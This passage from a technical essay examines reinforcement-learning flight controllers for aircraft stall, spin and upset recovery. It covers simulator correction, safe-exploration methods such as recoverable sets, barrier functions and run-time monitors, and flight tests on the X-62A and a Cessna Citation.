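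For a simple stall, engineers could probably keep the policy from relying on rolling left by giving the simulated aircraft a sudden roll of random strength and direction whenever it stalls. The policy would then do better by reducing the angle of attack first, as the FAA wants pilots to do. Randomizing the simulation is much harder for a developed spin, because engineers know less about which forces to vary and by how much.

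### Correcting the simulator with flight data

Engineers can also measure the simulator's errors and correct them. They fly the aircraft, record its motion, and subtract the simulator's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration at each moment. They then fit a function that predicts this difference from the aircraft's state and commands, add it to the simulator, and retrain the policy. The Stanford team did something similar with its helicopters.

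Swift, the racing drone from 2023, is the best-known later example, described by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, published in Nature. The team first trained a policy in a simulator, then flew it on the real track while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. The recordings showed how far off the drone's own position estimate was and how its real acceleration differed from the predicted one. The team added both kinds of error to the simulator and continued training there.

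Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest race time. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. The corrected simulator had therefore produced a policy that was fast enough to win, but the designers had not trained Swift to recover from a collision. TII's drone had the same weakness in 2026.

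Corrections to a simulator are reliable only near the states covered by their data. Laps of a race track provide plenty of data about fast turns but almost none about tumbling after a collision. Correcting a model of a spin would require recordings of real spins, and a new policy might still steer the aircraft into states that the recordings don't cover. Scale models like AirSTAR make recording spins affordable, because losing one costs far less than losing an airliner, and they carry nobody on board.

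A controller could also learn without a simulator. Fletcher's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Application of Reinforcement Learning to the Flight Control*, proposes a system that would learn aerobatics only from real flights, though so far the system has run only as a proof of concept in simulation.

### Adapting after take-off

A policy can also adjust to the aircraft it is flying. One method, rapid motor adaptation, trains two networks. In the simulator, the policy learns to fly using a compressed description of each aircraft's true physical properties, such as its weight. A second network then learns to estimate that description from the aircraft's recent movements and the commands that caused them. In real flight the true values are unknown, so the policy uses the second network's estimates.

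Unlike in online learning, the weights of both networks stay frozen and only the estimate changes, so the policy doesn't need to explore.

*Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025) describes a test of the method on a real quadrotor. The researchers switched off the rotors in mid-air and let the drone fall for one to three seconds, sometimes flipping over, before the policy restarted them. The drone recovered in all 13 trials. This is encouraging, but 13 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five. The second network updated its estimate only four times a second, while the policy acted about 400 times a second, so in a short recovery the policy itself may have been mostly responsible for the success.

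Adaptation has limits that matter more for an aeroplane. The second network can only describe aircraft like those it was trained on. If none of them had a damaged tail, it will describe a real aircraft with that damage as some other kind, and the policy may respond wrongly.

The estimator also can't get useful data about a stalled wing until the stall has begun. Sayyed and colleagues' simulated F-18 was yawing at about 84 degrees per second, so it would turn about 21 degrees between updates if the estimator ran four times a second. A faster estimator would help, but it would have less data for each estimate.

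### Recoveries tested in real flight

Learned recovery policies have worked on real quadrotors for almost a decade. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues threw a drone into the air upside down at 5 metres per second, and their policy stabilised it.

In *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019), a policy trained for a tiny quadrotor called the Crazyflie recovered that drone from 80 per cent of all throws, and from up to 100 per cent of throws that tilted it by no more than about 35 degrees. On other quadrotors, which it had not trained for, the same policy recovered from at least 90 per cent of the moderate throws but only about half of the more violent ones. An average over all throws would have hidden this drop, which came in the situations where recovery matters most.

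In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone whose rotors could push in either direction started on the ground, sometimes upside down, and had to right itself and hover. The policy trained in the simulator worked on the real drone without further training, including in wind and with extra weight. The researchers had simulated the response of the motors and the drone's motion sensor in detail, which is much easier than simulating a stalled wing.

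Nobody appears to have published a flight test of a learned stall or spin recovery on a real aeroplane of any size. In the closest tests, the Bristol landings, the learned policy stalled the aeroplane and a conventional autopilot then tried to recover it.

The work on upset recovery has not been tested in flight. Demir and colleagues tested their policies only in simulators, as did Sayyed and colleagues. *Aircraft upset recovery strategy and pilot assistance system*, the Chinese study that trained on 4,196 upset states, combined simulation with ground tests. Sayyed and Sinha tested a learned policy combined with a conventional controller from 1,000 random starting conditions, and it consistently reached its target. But an error in the aerodynamic tables could affect all 1,000 results.

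### Which failures simulation can teach

Simulation is most useful when the airflow stays attached to the wings. An aeroplane that is upside down or climbing steeply, but not stalled, obeys much the same aerodynamics as in normal flight. If Demir and colleagues' inverted recovery keeps the angle of attack below the critical angle, it is a reasonable candidate for a real test. Simulation is similarly useful for a tumbling quadrotor and for failures that engineers can measure in advance, such as the loss of an engine or a slow actuator.

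A simple stall is a harder case. In a varied simulator, a policy can learn to reduce the angle of attack first, because this works for nearly every way a wing might stall. It can't learn there exactly how much height the aircraft will lose during the recovery, so engineers would have to measure that in flight.

Engineers can use a simulator to find possible recoveries from spins and deep stalls, but not to confirm that they work. These recoveries depend on separated airflow, which the simulator's aerodynamic tables describe least accurately, so a policy may succeed only because of errors in the tables. Structural damage is even harder to simulate. Engineers could model a wing folding as Neil Williams's did, but a break slightly further along the same wing would make the aircraft fly differently, and they would have no measurements for that case.

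The obvious next step, at least for spins, is a flight test. A team could train a policy for a scale model like AirSTAR, then put the real model into a spin at a safe height, with a safety pilot ready to take over. The team should record how much height the simulator predicts the model will lose during recovery before the flight, and compare that with the actual loss afterward.

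## How can exploration be kept where the aircraft can still be saved?

Even a scale model with a safety pilot needs limits on what a learning program may try in the air. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to set them. In bounded exploration, engineers find a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm, and the program acts freely inside it. A drone high above an empty field is in such a region, because somebody has time to take over after a mistake. The second way is to let the program try anything that a trusted controller could still recover from. For example, it could dive towards the ground as long as an ordinary autopilot would have room to pull out.

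Both proposals depend on knowing, at every moment, whether the aircraft can still be saved.

### The recoverable set

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish between obeying the limits now and being able to keep obeying them. The constraint set, C, contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment. An aeroplane 50 metres above the ground in a steep, fast dive is still in C, although nothing can save it. The recoverable set, R, leaves such states out:

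R = the states in C from which some sequence of available commands keeps the aircraft in C from then on

Mathematicians call R the viability kernel. It depends on what the controls can do, so a jammed elevator makes it smaller.

Suppose an aeroplane is diving at V = 100 metres per second, 60 degrees below the horizontal, and its backup controller can pull n = 4 g. For flight with the wings level, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use the equation

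rate of change of pitch angle = (g / V) × (n − cos θ)

where θ is the pitch angle. Their model sets the angle of attack to zero, so θ is also the flight path angle. The path curves most slowly at the bottom of the dive, where cos θ is 1. If it curved that slowly all the way, it would be part of a circle with a radius of V² / (g × (n − 1)), or 340 metres, and the aeroplane would lose

340 × (1 − cos 60°) = 170 metres

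The full equation gives 157 metres at constant speed, so the circle is slightly cautious.

The controller also needs time to detect the danger and move the controls. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the aeroplane drops another 130 metres (100 × sin 60° × 1.5). The controller must therefore take over at least 300 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the model. The next table shows how large that margin might be.

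| What the calculation got wrong | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 130 m | 170 m | 300 m |
| The delay is 2 seconds | 173 m | 170 m | 343 m |
| Gravity speeds the aeroplane up during the delay (ignoring drag) | 138 m | 216 m | 354 m |
| The aeroplane manages only 3 g | 130 m | 255 m | 385 m |
| All three | 188 m | 349 m | 537 m |

Three modest errors together almost double the height required. Their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects because a longer delay also gives the aeroplane more time to speed up, and the height lost in the pull-out grows with the square of the speed.

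The calculation also assumes that the wing is not stalled. Since a 4 g pull doubles the stall speed, only an aeroplane that stalls below 50 metres per second in level flight could make this pull-out at 100 metres per second. If the wing has already stalled, the controller must first lower the angle of attack and gain speed, and the formula does not include the height lost in doing so.

### Calculating the boundary

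A dive with the wings level is simple enough to work out by hand. For more complicated motion, engineers can use reachability analysis, which works backwards from disasters to find every state from which no command can avoid them. The remaining states are the recoverable set. The result is exact for the chosen model, apart from small numerical errors, and can allow for gusts up to a chosen strength.

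The difficulty is the amount of computation. The usual method divides the range of each variable into steps and calculates a value for every combination. With 50 steps each, the three variables of a level-winged dive (height, pitch angle and load factor) give 125,000 combinations. The eight variables in Singletary and colleagues' full model would give about 39 trillion.

Their alternative is to choose one backup manoeuvre in advance. At each moment, a computer simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. The current state counts as safe if the simulated aircraft breaks no limit and ends in a condition that the backup can hold indefinitely. In symbols, the safety margin is

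h(x) = the smaller of (a) the lowest margin at any point during the simulated manoeuvre and (b) the margin by which the manoeuvre ends in a safe condition

In the dive example, h is the aeroplane's height minus 300 metres. A single simulated manoeuvre replaces the trillions of combinations, but the resulting set includes only the states that this backup can save, and a better backup might save more.

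Barrier functions use a margin like h to limit the program gradually. The usual rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If α is 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink by up to 100 metres per second when it is 200 metres, by up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres, and not at all when it reaches zero. At each moment, software looks among the commands that satisfy this rule for the one closest to the program's choice. If such a command always exists and the model is right, the aircraft never leaves the safe set.

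Singletary and colleagues use a blend, which is easier to compute:

command = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

If β is 0.01 per metre, the backup has 5 per cent of the control when the margin is 300 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and all of it at zero. They prove that sharing control this way also keeps the modelled aircraft inside the safe set, and have flown the method on the X-62A with a human pilot giving the desired commands. But their model treats the aircraft as a single point with no angle of attack or sideslip, so it cannot represent a stall or a spin.

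### A monitor with a backup controller

In the simplest arrangement, a run-time monitor passes on the program's commands unchanged until the margin gets too small, then switches completely to the backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not depend on which controller the monitor supervises. Engineers therefore do not have to prove anything about the neural network, and they can retrain it without repeating the proof. This suits an exploring program, whose policy keeps changing.

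Engineers still have to check the monitor, the backup and the model that predicts what the backup will do. If the real aircraft differs much from that model, the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can allow for this by requiring the backup to succeed in a range of models, but the program then has less room to explore.

A monitor used during training is often called a shield, and it affects what the program learns. Suppose the program dives, the backup pulls out at 300 metres, and the flight continues. If the training data attribute the later rewards to the program's commands, the program may learn that diving at the ground is harmless. Engineers could record the backup's commands instead, or count every takeover as a failure. But if the penalty for a takeover is too large, the program will stay well away from the boundary and learn little about the difficult states near it.

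### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter jets have carried a monitor and backup of this kind since 2014, when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the US Air Force's F-16s. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. The pilot can override it.

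*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that the system contains no machine learning and acts only after a human pilot would have acted. Taking over earlier would be safer in a single dive, but it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the jet levelled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

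The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. One round of testing before it entered service included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

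Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, helped to develop the system. The list of rescues is good evidence that a simple backup can protect an aircraft when nobody can fully verify its primary controller, here the pilot. But the list does not show how often the system failed or took over unnecessarily.

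It also provides limited evidence about upsets. AFRL lists the causes of these crashes as unconsciousness, disorientation, distraction, overload and fixation on a target. In each case, the pilot has stopped flying properly but the aircraft still responds normally, so rolling and pulling up will work. In a spin, however, pulling up would keep the wing stalled.

### Exploring only where the program can get back

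The methods so far need a backup controller that engineers already trust. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, instead ask whether the program could find its own way home. The program starts with a set of possible models of the aircraft and a probability for each. Its exploration is safe at level δ if, when somebody calls it back at a random moment,

probability that a return policy reaches the home state ≥ δ

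For a helicopter learning to fly, home could mean being safely on the ground.

The same return policy must work in all the models. Suppose left rudder stops a spin in one model and right rudder stops it in another, and there is time for only one attempt. Each model has a recovery, but the program has no way to determine which one to use, so entering the spin is unsafe.

Averaging the models does not solve the problem either. Suppose a control movement always stops the spin in one model and never does in the other, and the two are equally likely. In the average model it works half the time, so at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. In reality, the chance is still one half, because the attempts either all work or all fail.

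Deciding whether any safe exploration policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that a computer can check efficiently. It subtracts a penalty wherever the effect of an action is uncertain. The test may reject some safe exploration, but any policy that passes meets the guarantee, provided that the initial probabilities were reasonable.

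The method was tested on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares and on simulated Martian terrain, both far simpler than an aircraft. It also relies on generalising from similar states to learn about a state before visiting it, which works in normal flight but not across the critical angle of attack.

The level δ also has to be very high. At 0.999, the program could still lose about six aircraft in 6,000 flights.

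### Putting a limit on failures

Constrained learning accepts some risk openly. Engineers choose a maximum acceptable probability of failure, χ, and the program looks for the policy with

the highest expected reward, subject to: probability of failure ≤ χ

A common way to solve this is to maximise the reward minus λ × (probability of failure − χ), where χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure. The algorithm raises λ when the program fails more often than χ and lowers it when the program fails less often. Engineers therefore choose an acceptable failure rate rather than guess at a penalty, such as the 1,000 points in Sayyed and colleagues' study.

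The constraint applies to the average over many episodes, so it does not protect any particular flight. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that many of these methods also meet the limit only once training has finished. That is enough in a simulator but not for training on a real aircraft.

Researchers have applied constrained learning to upsets such as the deep stall. In *Deep-stall recovery control based on safety-constrained reinforcement learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the recovery of an aircraft with a V-shaped tail between two layers. The upper layer is a learned policy that sets how fast the aircraft should rotate, trained with a form of proximal policy optimisation that turns the safety constraints into penalties. The lower layer is a conventional controller that moves the control surfaces to produce that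 rotation, provably within a time set in advance.

Li and colleagues report that the strategy was fast, robust and safe in simulations, including tests with randomly varied conditions. Dividing the work this way is sensible because the program does not have to learn how to move each surface. But if the surfaces are too weak to produce a rotation, as they may be in a deep stall, no controller can produce it. The proof is therefore only as reliable as the model's estimate of how well the surfaces still work. The program also practised in simulation, so the constraints shaped its final policy but did not protect a real aircraft while it learned.

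### Learning to recognise danger

Bharadhwaj and colleagues want the program to stay fairly safe during training too, without a trusted controller or a model. They train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. They deliberately make its estimates too high, especially for actions the current policy favours but the data do not cover.

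Before each action, the program draws a candidate action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate of how dangerous it is. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program draws again, up to 100 times. If every candidate is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. In a spin that nobody knows how to stop, the program would still choose an action this way, but the action might not work.

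In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is no more than

χ + sampling error − allowance for the critic's pessimism + γ × √(2d) × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, d limits how much one update can change the policy, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions could change the danger in any one state. With γ at 0.99 and d and ε both at 0.01, the last term is about 14, although a probability cannot exceed 1. This makes the bound useful only if the updates are extremely small or the critic is extremely pessimistic, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

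The critic also needs examples of failures before it can recognise them, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that a program learning purely from its own experience cannot avoid every failure. Engineers could first train the critic on simulated crashes. It would then start out cautious in the air, but would also inherit the simulator's errors in modelling stalled flight.

### A learned command plus a conventional controller

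Sayyed and Sinha combine learned and conventional control in another way, by adding their commands together. Their simulated F-18 uses

command = learned command + ζ × sliding mode command

The authority factor, ζ, controls how much the conventional sliding mode controller contributes. It is zero while the angle of attack, sideslip and bank angle are all within about 3 degrees of their targets, so the learned policy flies alone. If any of them strays further, ζ becomes 1 and the sliding mode controller acts alongside the policy. The controller switches off only at a smaller error, which prevents rapid switching. A filter keeps the learned command within limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move.

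The stability proof requires

ζ × ε > largest error from the learned command + largest outside disturbance

where ε is now the minimum strength of the sliding mode correction. In other words, the conventional controller has to be strong enough to overcome the worst thing that the learned policy and the weather could do together.

The proof has two gaps. When ζ is zero, the left side is zero too, so the condition fails whenever the learned policy flies alone. Sayyed and Sinha argue that errors stay small in that region, but they base this on observation rather than on the proof. The proof also assumes that the control surfaces can deliver the full correction. In a violent spin they may already be at their limits, where commanding more elevator has no effect.

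In the test from 1,000 random starts, the final angle of attack was mostly within half a degree of the 20-degree target, and at least half of the runs settled well before 10 seconds. But the starts went no higher than an angle of attack of 60 degrees and a yaw rate of 30 degrees per second. The flat spin in Sayyed and colleagues' earlier study exceeded both limits, so none of the runs started in a spin like that one.

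A separate simulation compared three controllers in a spin. The learned policy alone reached the target angle of attack first, the combination was almost as fast, and the sliding mode controller alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer. At the earlier study's descent rate of 208 feet per second, the aircraft would lose roughly 1,700 to 2,100 feet in that extra time. The combination also moved the control surfaces much more smoothly than the learned policy alone. All these results come from one training run. The learned policy alone also flew without the filter used in the combination, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the smoothness came from the sliding mode controller.

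Sayyed and Sinha tested a policy that was only partly trained, for 10 million steps instead of 120 million. Alone, it overshot its targets and left the aircraft yawing for a long time. With the sliding mode controller added, it overshot less and the rotation died away. A program could therefore practise in the air with help from a conventional controller before its own policy was good enough to fly unaided. But the tests were only in simulation, and the sliding mode controller relies on the same equations as the simulator, so an error in those equations could make it fail in a real spin.

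### Why a safe boundary can keep spins out

Bounded exploration has a basic problem when the aim is to learn upset recovery. The program cannot practise getting out of spins unless the boundary includes them, but then the backup controller has to be able to stop a spin. Engineers who had such a controller would have less need for a learned policy.

An aircraft in some spin states could be saved, though nobody yet knows how. These states are in the recoverable set R but outside the smaller set that any known backup can protect. A new recovery technique would be most valuable there, but a working monitor will keep the program out, as will any method that requires strong evidence that the aircraft can recover.

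In most training aeroplanes, a backup controller could fly the standard spin drill, so a learning program could safely explore ordinary spins at a good height and perhaps learn to lose less height in recovery. Crespo and colleagues' pilot-like controller, which recovered from all seven simulated upsets, is another possible backup. No controller can serve as a backup in a flat spin with no known recovery.

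Engineers can widen the boundary in steps as the backup improves. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a beginner learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down, and goes a little higher each time, staying low enough that switching it off would do no damage. A program could similarly improve its own backup. In the dive example, a backup that pulls only 3 g has to take over at 385 metres. If the program learns to pull 4 g reliably while staying above that height, engineers can freeze the improved policy, use it as the new backup, and lower the boundary to 300 metres plus a margin. The program never has to go where the current backup could not save it.

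The same approach could work for the early part of a spin. The program could learn to stop the rotation after a quarter of a turn, then after half a turn, and so on. Each step relies on the previous recovery still working in a slightly worse state. But a rotation that would have died away can suddenly become self-sustaining, and a recovery that worked every time before that change may fail just after it.

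Starting at a higher altitude gives the program more time to experiment. Suppose the F-18 from Sayyed and colleagues' study starts its spin at 20,000 feet, and a trusted recovery needs 4,000 feet plus a 1,000-foot margin. The aircraft falls at 208 feet per second, so the program has about 72 seconds before the backup must take over. If the spin began at 8,500 feet, it would have about 17 seconds. But the extra height only delays the crash unless the backup can stop the spin.

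A recovery parachute on the tail can stop a spin even when the control surfaces have lost their effect, because it pulls on the aircraft directly. It provides a backup where the other methods have none, making otherwise unrecoverable states recoverable. The parachute can fail to open or to detach afterwards, so the boundary has to leave enough height for a pilot to bail out. Each deployment also ends the experiment and requires repacking the parachute, so it is better suited to testing a few promising recoveries than to thousands of random attempts.

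**Scale models.** With a small unmanned aircraft like NASA's AirSTAR, engineers can accept failures that would be unacceptable with a crew aboard, so in constrained learning they can choose a much larger χ. Six losses in 6,000 flights would cost money but kill no one, and the program could enter spins that no backup is known to stop. The recovery would still have to work on the full-size aircraft, where the air flows differently and the controls respond more slowly. But the program would have finished exploring by then, and a test pilot could try the frozen policy at high altitude with a parachute on the tail.

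## What happened when learning controllers flew real aeroplanes?

Learned controllers have flown crewed jets through dogfights and missile evasion, after doing all their learning on the ground. A few teams have also let a controller learn in the air, on a business jet and on small unmanned aircraft, but in much gentler flying. Nobody appears to have tested a learned spin recovery in flight.

### Learning to dogfight before take-off

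The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Air Combat Evolution to develop software for close-range air combat. The next year, one of its policies beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme then skipped planned tests on smaller aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more.

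Four organisations supplied the software. One of them, the defence company Shield AI, describes its method in *Autonomy for the World*. The company combined reinforcement learning with other techniques. Its policies fought millions of simulated dogfights a day in a league, where the best ones met increasingly capable opponents. To qualify for real flight, a policy had to win more than 90 per cent of its fights when attacking and lose fewer than 10 per cent when defending.

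The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The programme added such rules before the policies flew. Without them, a policy could win with turns that would break a real F-16, which may explain some of the early victories over human pilots.

DARPA's policies probably relied on other software to move the control surfaces. When Singletary and colleagues tested their own software on the X-62A in September 2024, it sent commands for pitch rate and roll rate to a Lockheed Martin module, which converted them into movements of the surfaces. DARPA's policies used the same module. If they sent similar commands, they learned where to point the aircraft, while conventional software kept it stable.

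### What protected the pilots

The X-62A has a run-time monitor that dates from the late 1990s. It checks more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the monitor disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after such a "safety trip" the situation seems to get worse for a moment, then slowly improves. He rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

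Two pilots were on board, and either the crew or the monitor could disconnect the policy. The team also stopped an exercise if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another.

Because the monitor did not depend on the learned software, engineers could change that software quickly. AFRL reports that they could update a policy with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. But the monitor took control just when an upset might have begun, so the policies could not practise recovering from one.

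### From simulated opponents to real ones

The first 12 flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022, against simulated opponents. The aircraft behaved somewhat differently than in the simulator, but DARPA reported no major problems. By September 2023, the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. (Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, but Kohler, writing for the Air Force, gives 21 as the total.)

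In the dogfights of September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose with its opponent. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting.

The real flights exposed faults that the simulator had not. During early tests, pilots told Shield AI that its policy closed in too aggressively when it was about to shoot. They suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers added the rule to the policy's training in the simulator, and the policy became more precise and safer in later tests. This was trial and error in a real aircraft, but it relied on the pilots' judgement to spot the mistake and work out a remedy.

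Officials have not said who won the dogfights, citing national security, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights, and the commandant of the school told The Debrief that the policies broke none of the training rules. Neither statement includes how often the automatic monitor intervened. That number would help an engineer judge the policies, because each intervention marks a moment when the policy was heading for a limit.

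### An unexpected way to turn left

In autumn 2025, students at the school tested policies that Lockheed Martin had trained to evade missiles. The company began with dozens of policies and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best ones moved up through more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen real flights against simulated missiles. In each test, the policy flew until it dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew then took over.

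The policies usually flew manoeuvres that pilots expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But James Wang, an engineer on one of the flights, told Aerospace America that a policy once turned left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The push lifted the crew out of their seats as the aircraft curved left into a dive.

This works because a push can reverse the lift. An aircraft banked to the right normally turns right, since its lift points up and to the right. When the lift reverses, it points down and to the left.

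Among learned manoeuvres flown in crewed aircraft, this is probably the clearest example of one that surprised pilots. A fighter pilot on the project said that pilots would not recognise some of the policies' manoeuvres as traditional missile evasion. That doesn't show that this one was better than a normal turn, because the team was testing whether the policies would fly in the air as they had in the simulator, and some of the missiles were impossible to avoid. The simulator may also have understated how hard negative g is on a crew. Demir and colleagues' simulated jet trainer flew manoeuvres with strong negative g until they added a rule against it.

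Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and a successful transfer from simulation to flight. The company also tried software that compares a policy's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. This could help with upset recovery, because a growing difference would be an early warning that the simulator is wrong.

### Live targets and ordinary F-16s

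*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A's autonomous flights had not used real sensors or faced uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 the aircraft used an infrared sensor to find and follow a real T-38 jet. Its software made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. The software had to cope with noisy, incomplete sensor data, a problem that earlier tests had avoided. A safety pilot was still on board, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

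In a parallel series of tests that month, engineers tried new safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that they also installed autonomous software from a third-party supplier for that series.

On 16 July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that AI software had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM. The kit controls the aircraft without changing its core software, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to test several policies at once on a group of these aircraft, in combat beyond visual range. It mentions the pilot's switch but no automatic monitor like the X-62A's. The F-16's original flight computer, which limits angle of attack and load factor, presumably still offers some protection. A pilot alone would be a weaker safeguard in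 an upset, because the pilot would have to notice the problem, decide to take over and recover the aircraft within a few seconds.

### A business jet that learned in flight

Researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology tested a controller that learned from scratch in about a minute on a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engine business jet certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, report 21 trials from November 2022 and August 2023. The team reset the controller after each trial, so it carried nothing over to the next.

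In each trial, a computer commanded a pitch or roll rate, and the controller had to make the aircraft match it.

For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the system only collected data. In a typical pitch trial, the elevator moved up and down in a fixed pattern while the computer fitted a model of the aircraft's response:

next change in motion = F × latest change in motion + G × latest change in control position

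F describes how the aircraft's motion develops by itself, and G describes how strongly the aircraft responds to the controls. The model can be linear because it only has to predict small changes over a very short time. The computer updates F and G as new measurements arrive.

The controller then learns which control movements lead to the lowest total cost. The cost at each step is roughly

Q × (error in rotation rate)² + R × (control effort)²

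*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings for pitch as Q = 50 and R = 1, with a discount factor of 0.4. A penalty five steps ahead therefore counts for only about 1 per cent of its full value. Even at 20 steps a second, the slowest in the system, five steps take a quarter of a second. That is enough to hold a commanded rate, but the controller could not plan a stall recovery by itself, because the aeroplane has to lose height for several seconds before it can climb. A pilot or another program would have to decide which rates to command.

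The controller explores very little. The computer adds a small, regular oscillation to its commands so that there is always a response to measure, and engineers choose the oscillation's size in advance.

In the first ten trials, the system learned the model, trained the controller, and froze both before the test. In the later trials, learning continued throughout the test. The table includes 15 more trials from December 2023, which the team reported in the second paper.

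| Trials | Number | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen before the test, pitch | 7 | 5 |
| Frozen before the test, roll | 3 | 0 |
| Continuous learning, pitch | 3 | 3 |
| Continuous learning, roll | 17 | 17 |
| Continuous learning, roll, with flaps or landing gear moving during the trial | 6 | 4 |

In two of the early failures, parameters in the fitted model had the wrong sign, and in one of those the controller's commands were also reversed. In two others, the aircraft drifted away from level flight. The aeroplane was crewed, and reversed elevator commands just after take-off could have been fatal, but these failures happened at least 2,000 metres up, with the aircraft flying well above its stall speed.

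Continuous learning looks much more reliable, but the team had gained experience by then. For example, they had found that the data-collection phase was too short in some trials. The standard for success was also fairly lenient, since the first trial counted as a success despite an oscillating response.

### What the flaps revealed

To imitate the effect of damage, the pilots changed the aircraft's shape by lowering the landing gear or extending the flaps, surfaces on the wing that add lift and drag. The controller received no information about the change. When the pilots made it before the trial began, the controller learned to fly the altered aircraft each time, though the aircraft oscillated slightly with the flaps at 40 degrees. The controller's learned parameters differed most from the normal ones at that setting, which suggests that it was adapting.

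In six of the December trials, the pilots made the changes while the controller was flying. It handled it when they lowered and raised the landing gear, and in all three trials where they moved the flaps to 15 degrees and back. But both times they went on to 40 degrees, the controller failed to meet the specification. It could learn to fly with the flaps at 40 degrees if they started there, but not if the pilots moved them there during the trial. A real failure would be more like the second case because it would change the aircraft mid-flight.

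Learning time is another problem. An aircraft falling at 208 feet per second, like Sayyed and colleagues' simulated F-18, would lose 4,160 feet during 20 seconds of data collection. That is about as much height as their policy needed for the whole recovery. A controller already trained on the normal aircraft might adapt faster, but these trials did not test that in an upset.

As a more traditional safeguard, the Citation's pilots could disconnect the servo motors through which the experimental computer moved the control surfaces. The normal yoke and pedals are mechanically connected to those surfaces, so the pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand. Engineers watched the controller's data during the flight. Beforehand, the team agreed with the pilots on the airspace and asked technicians what conditions the aircraft's equipment was certified for.

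### Searching for the worst possible aircraft

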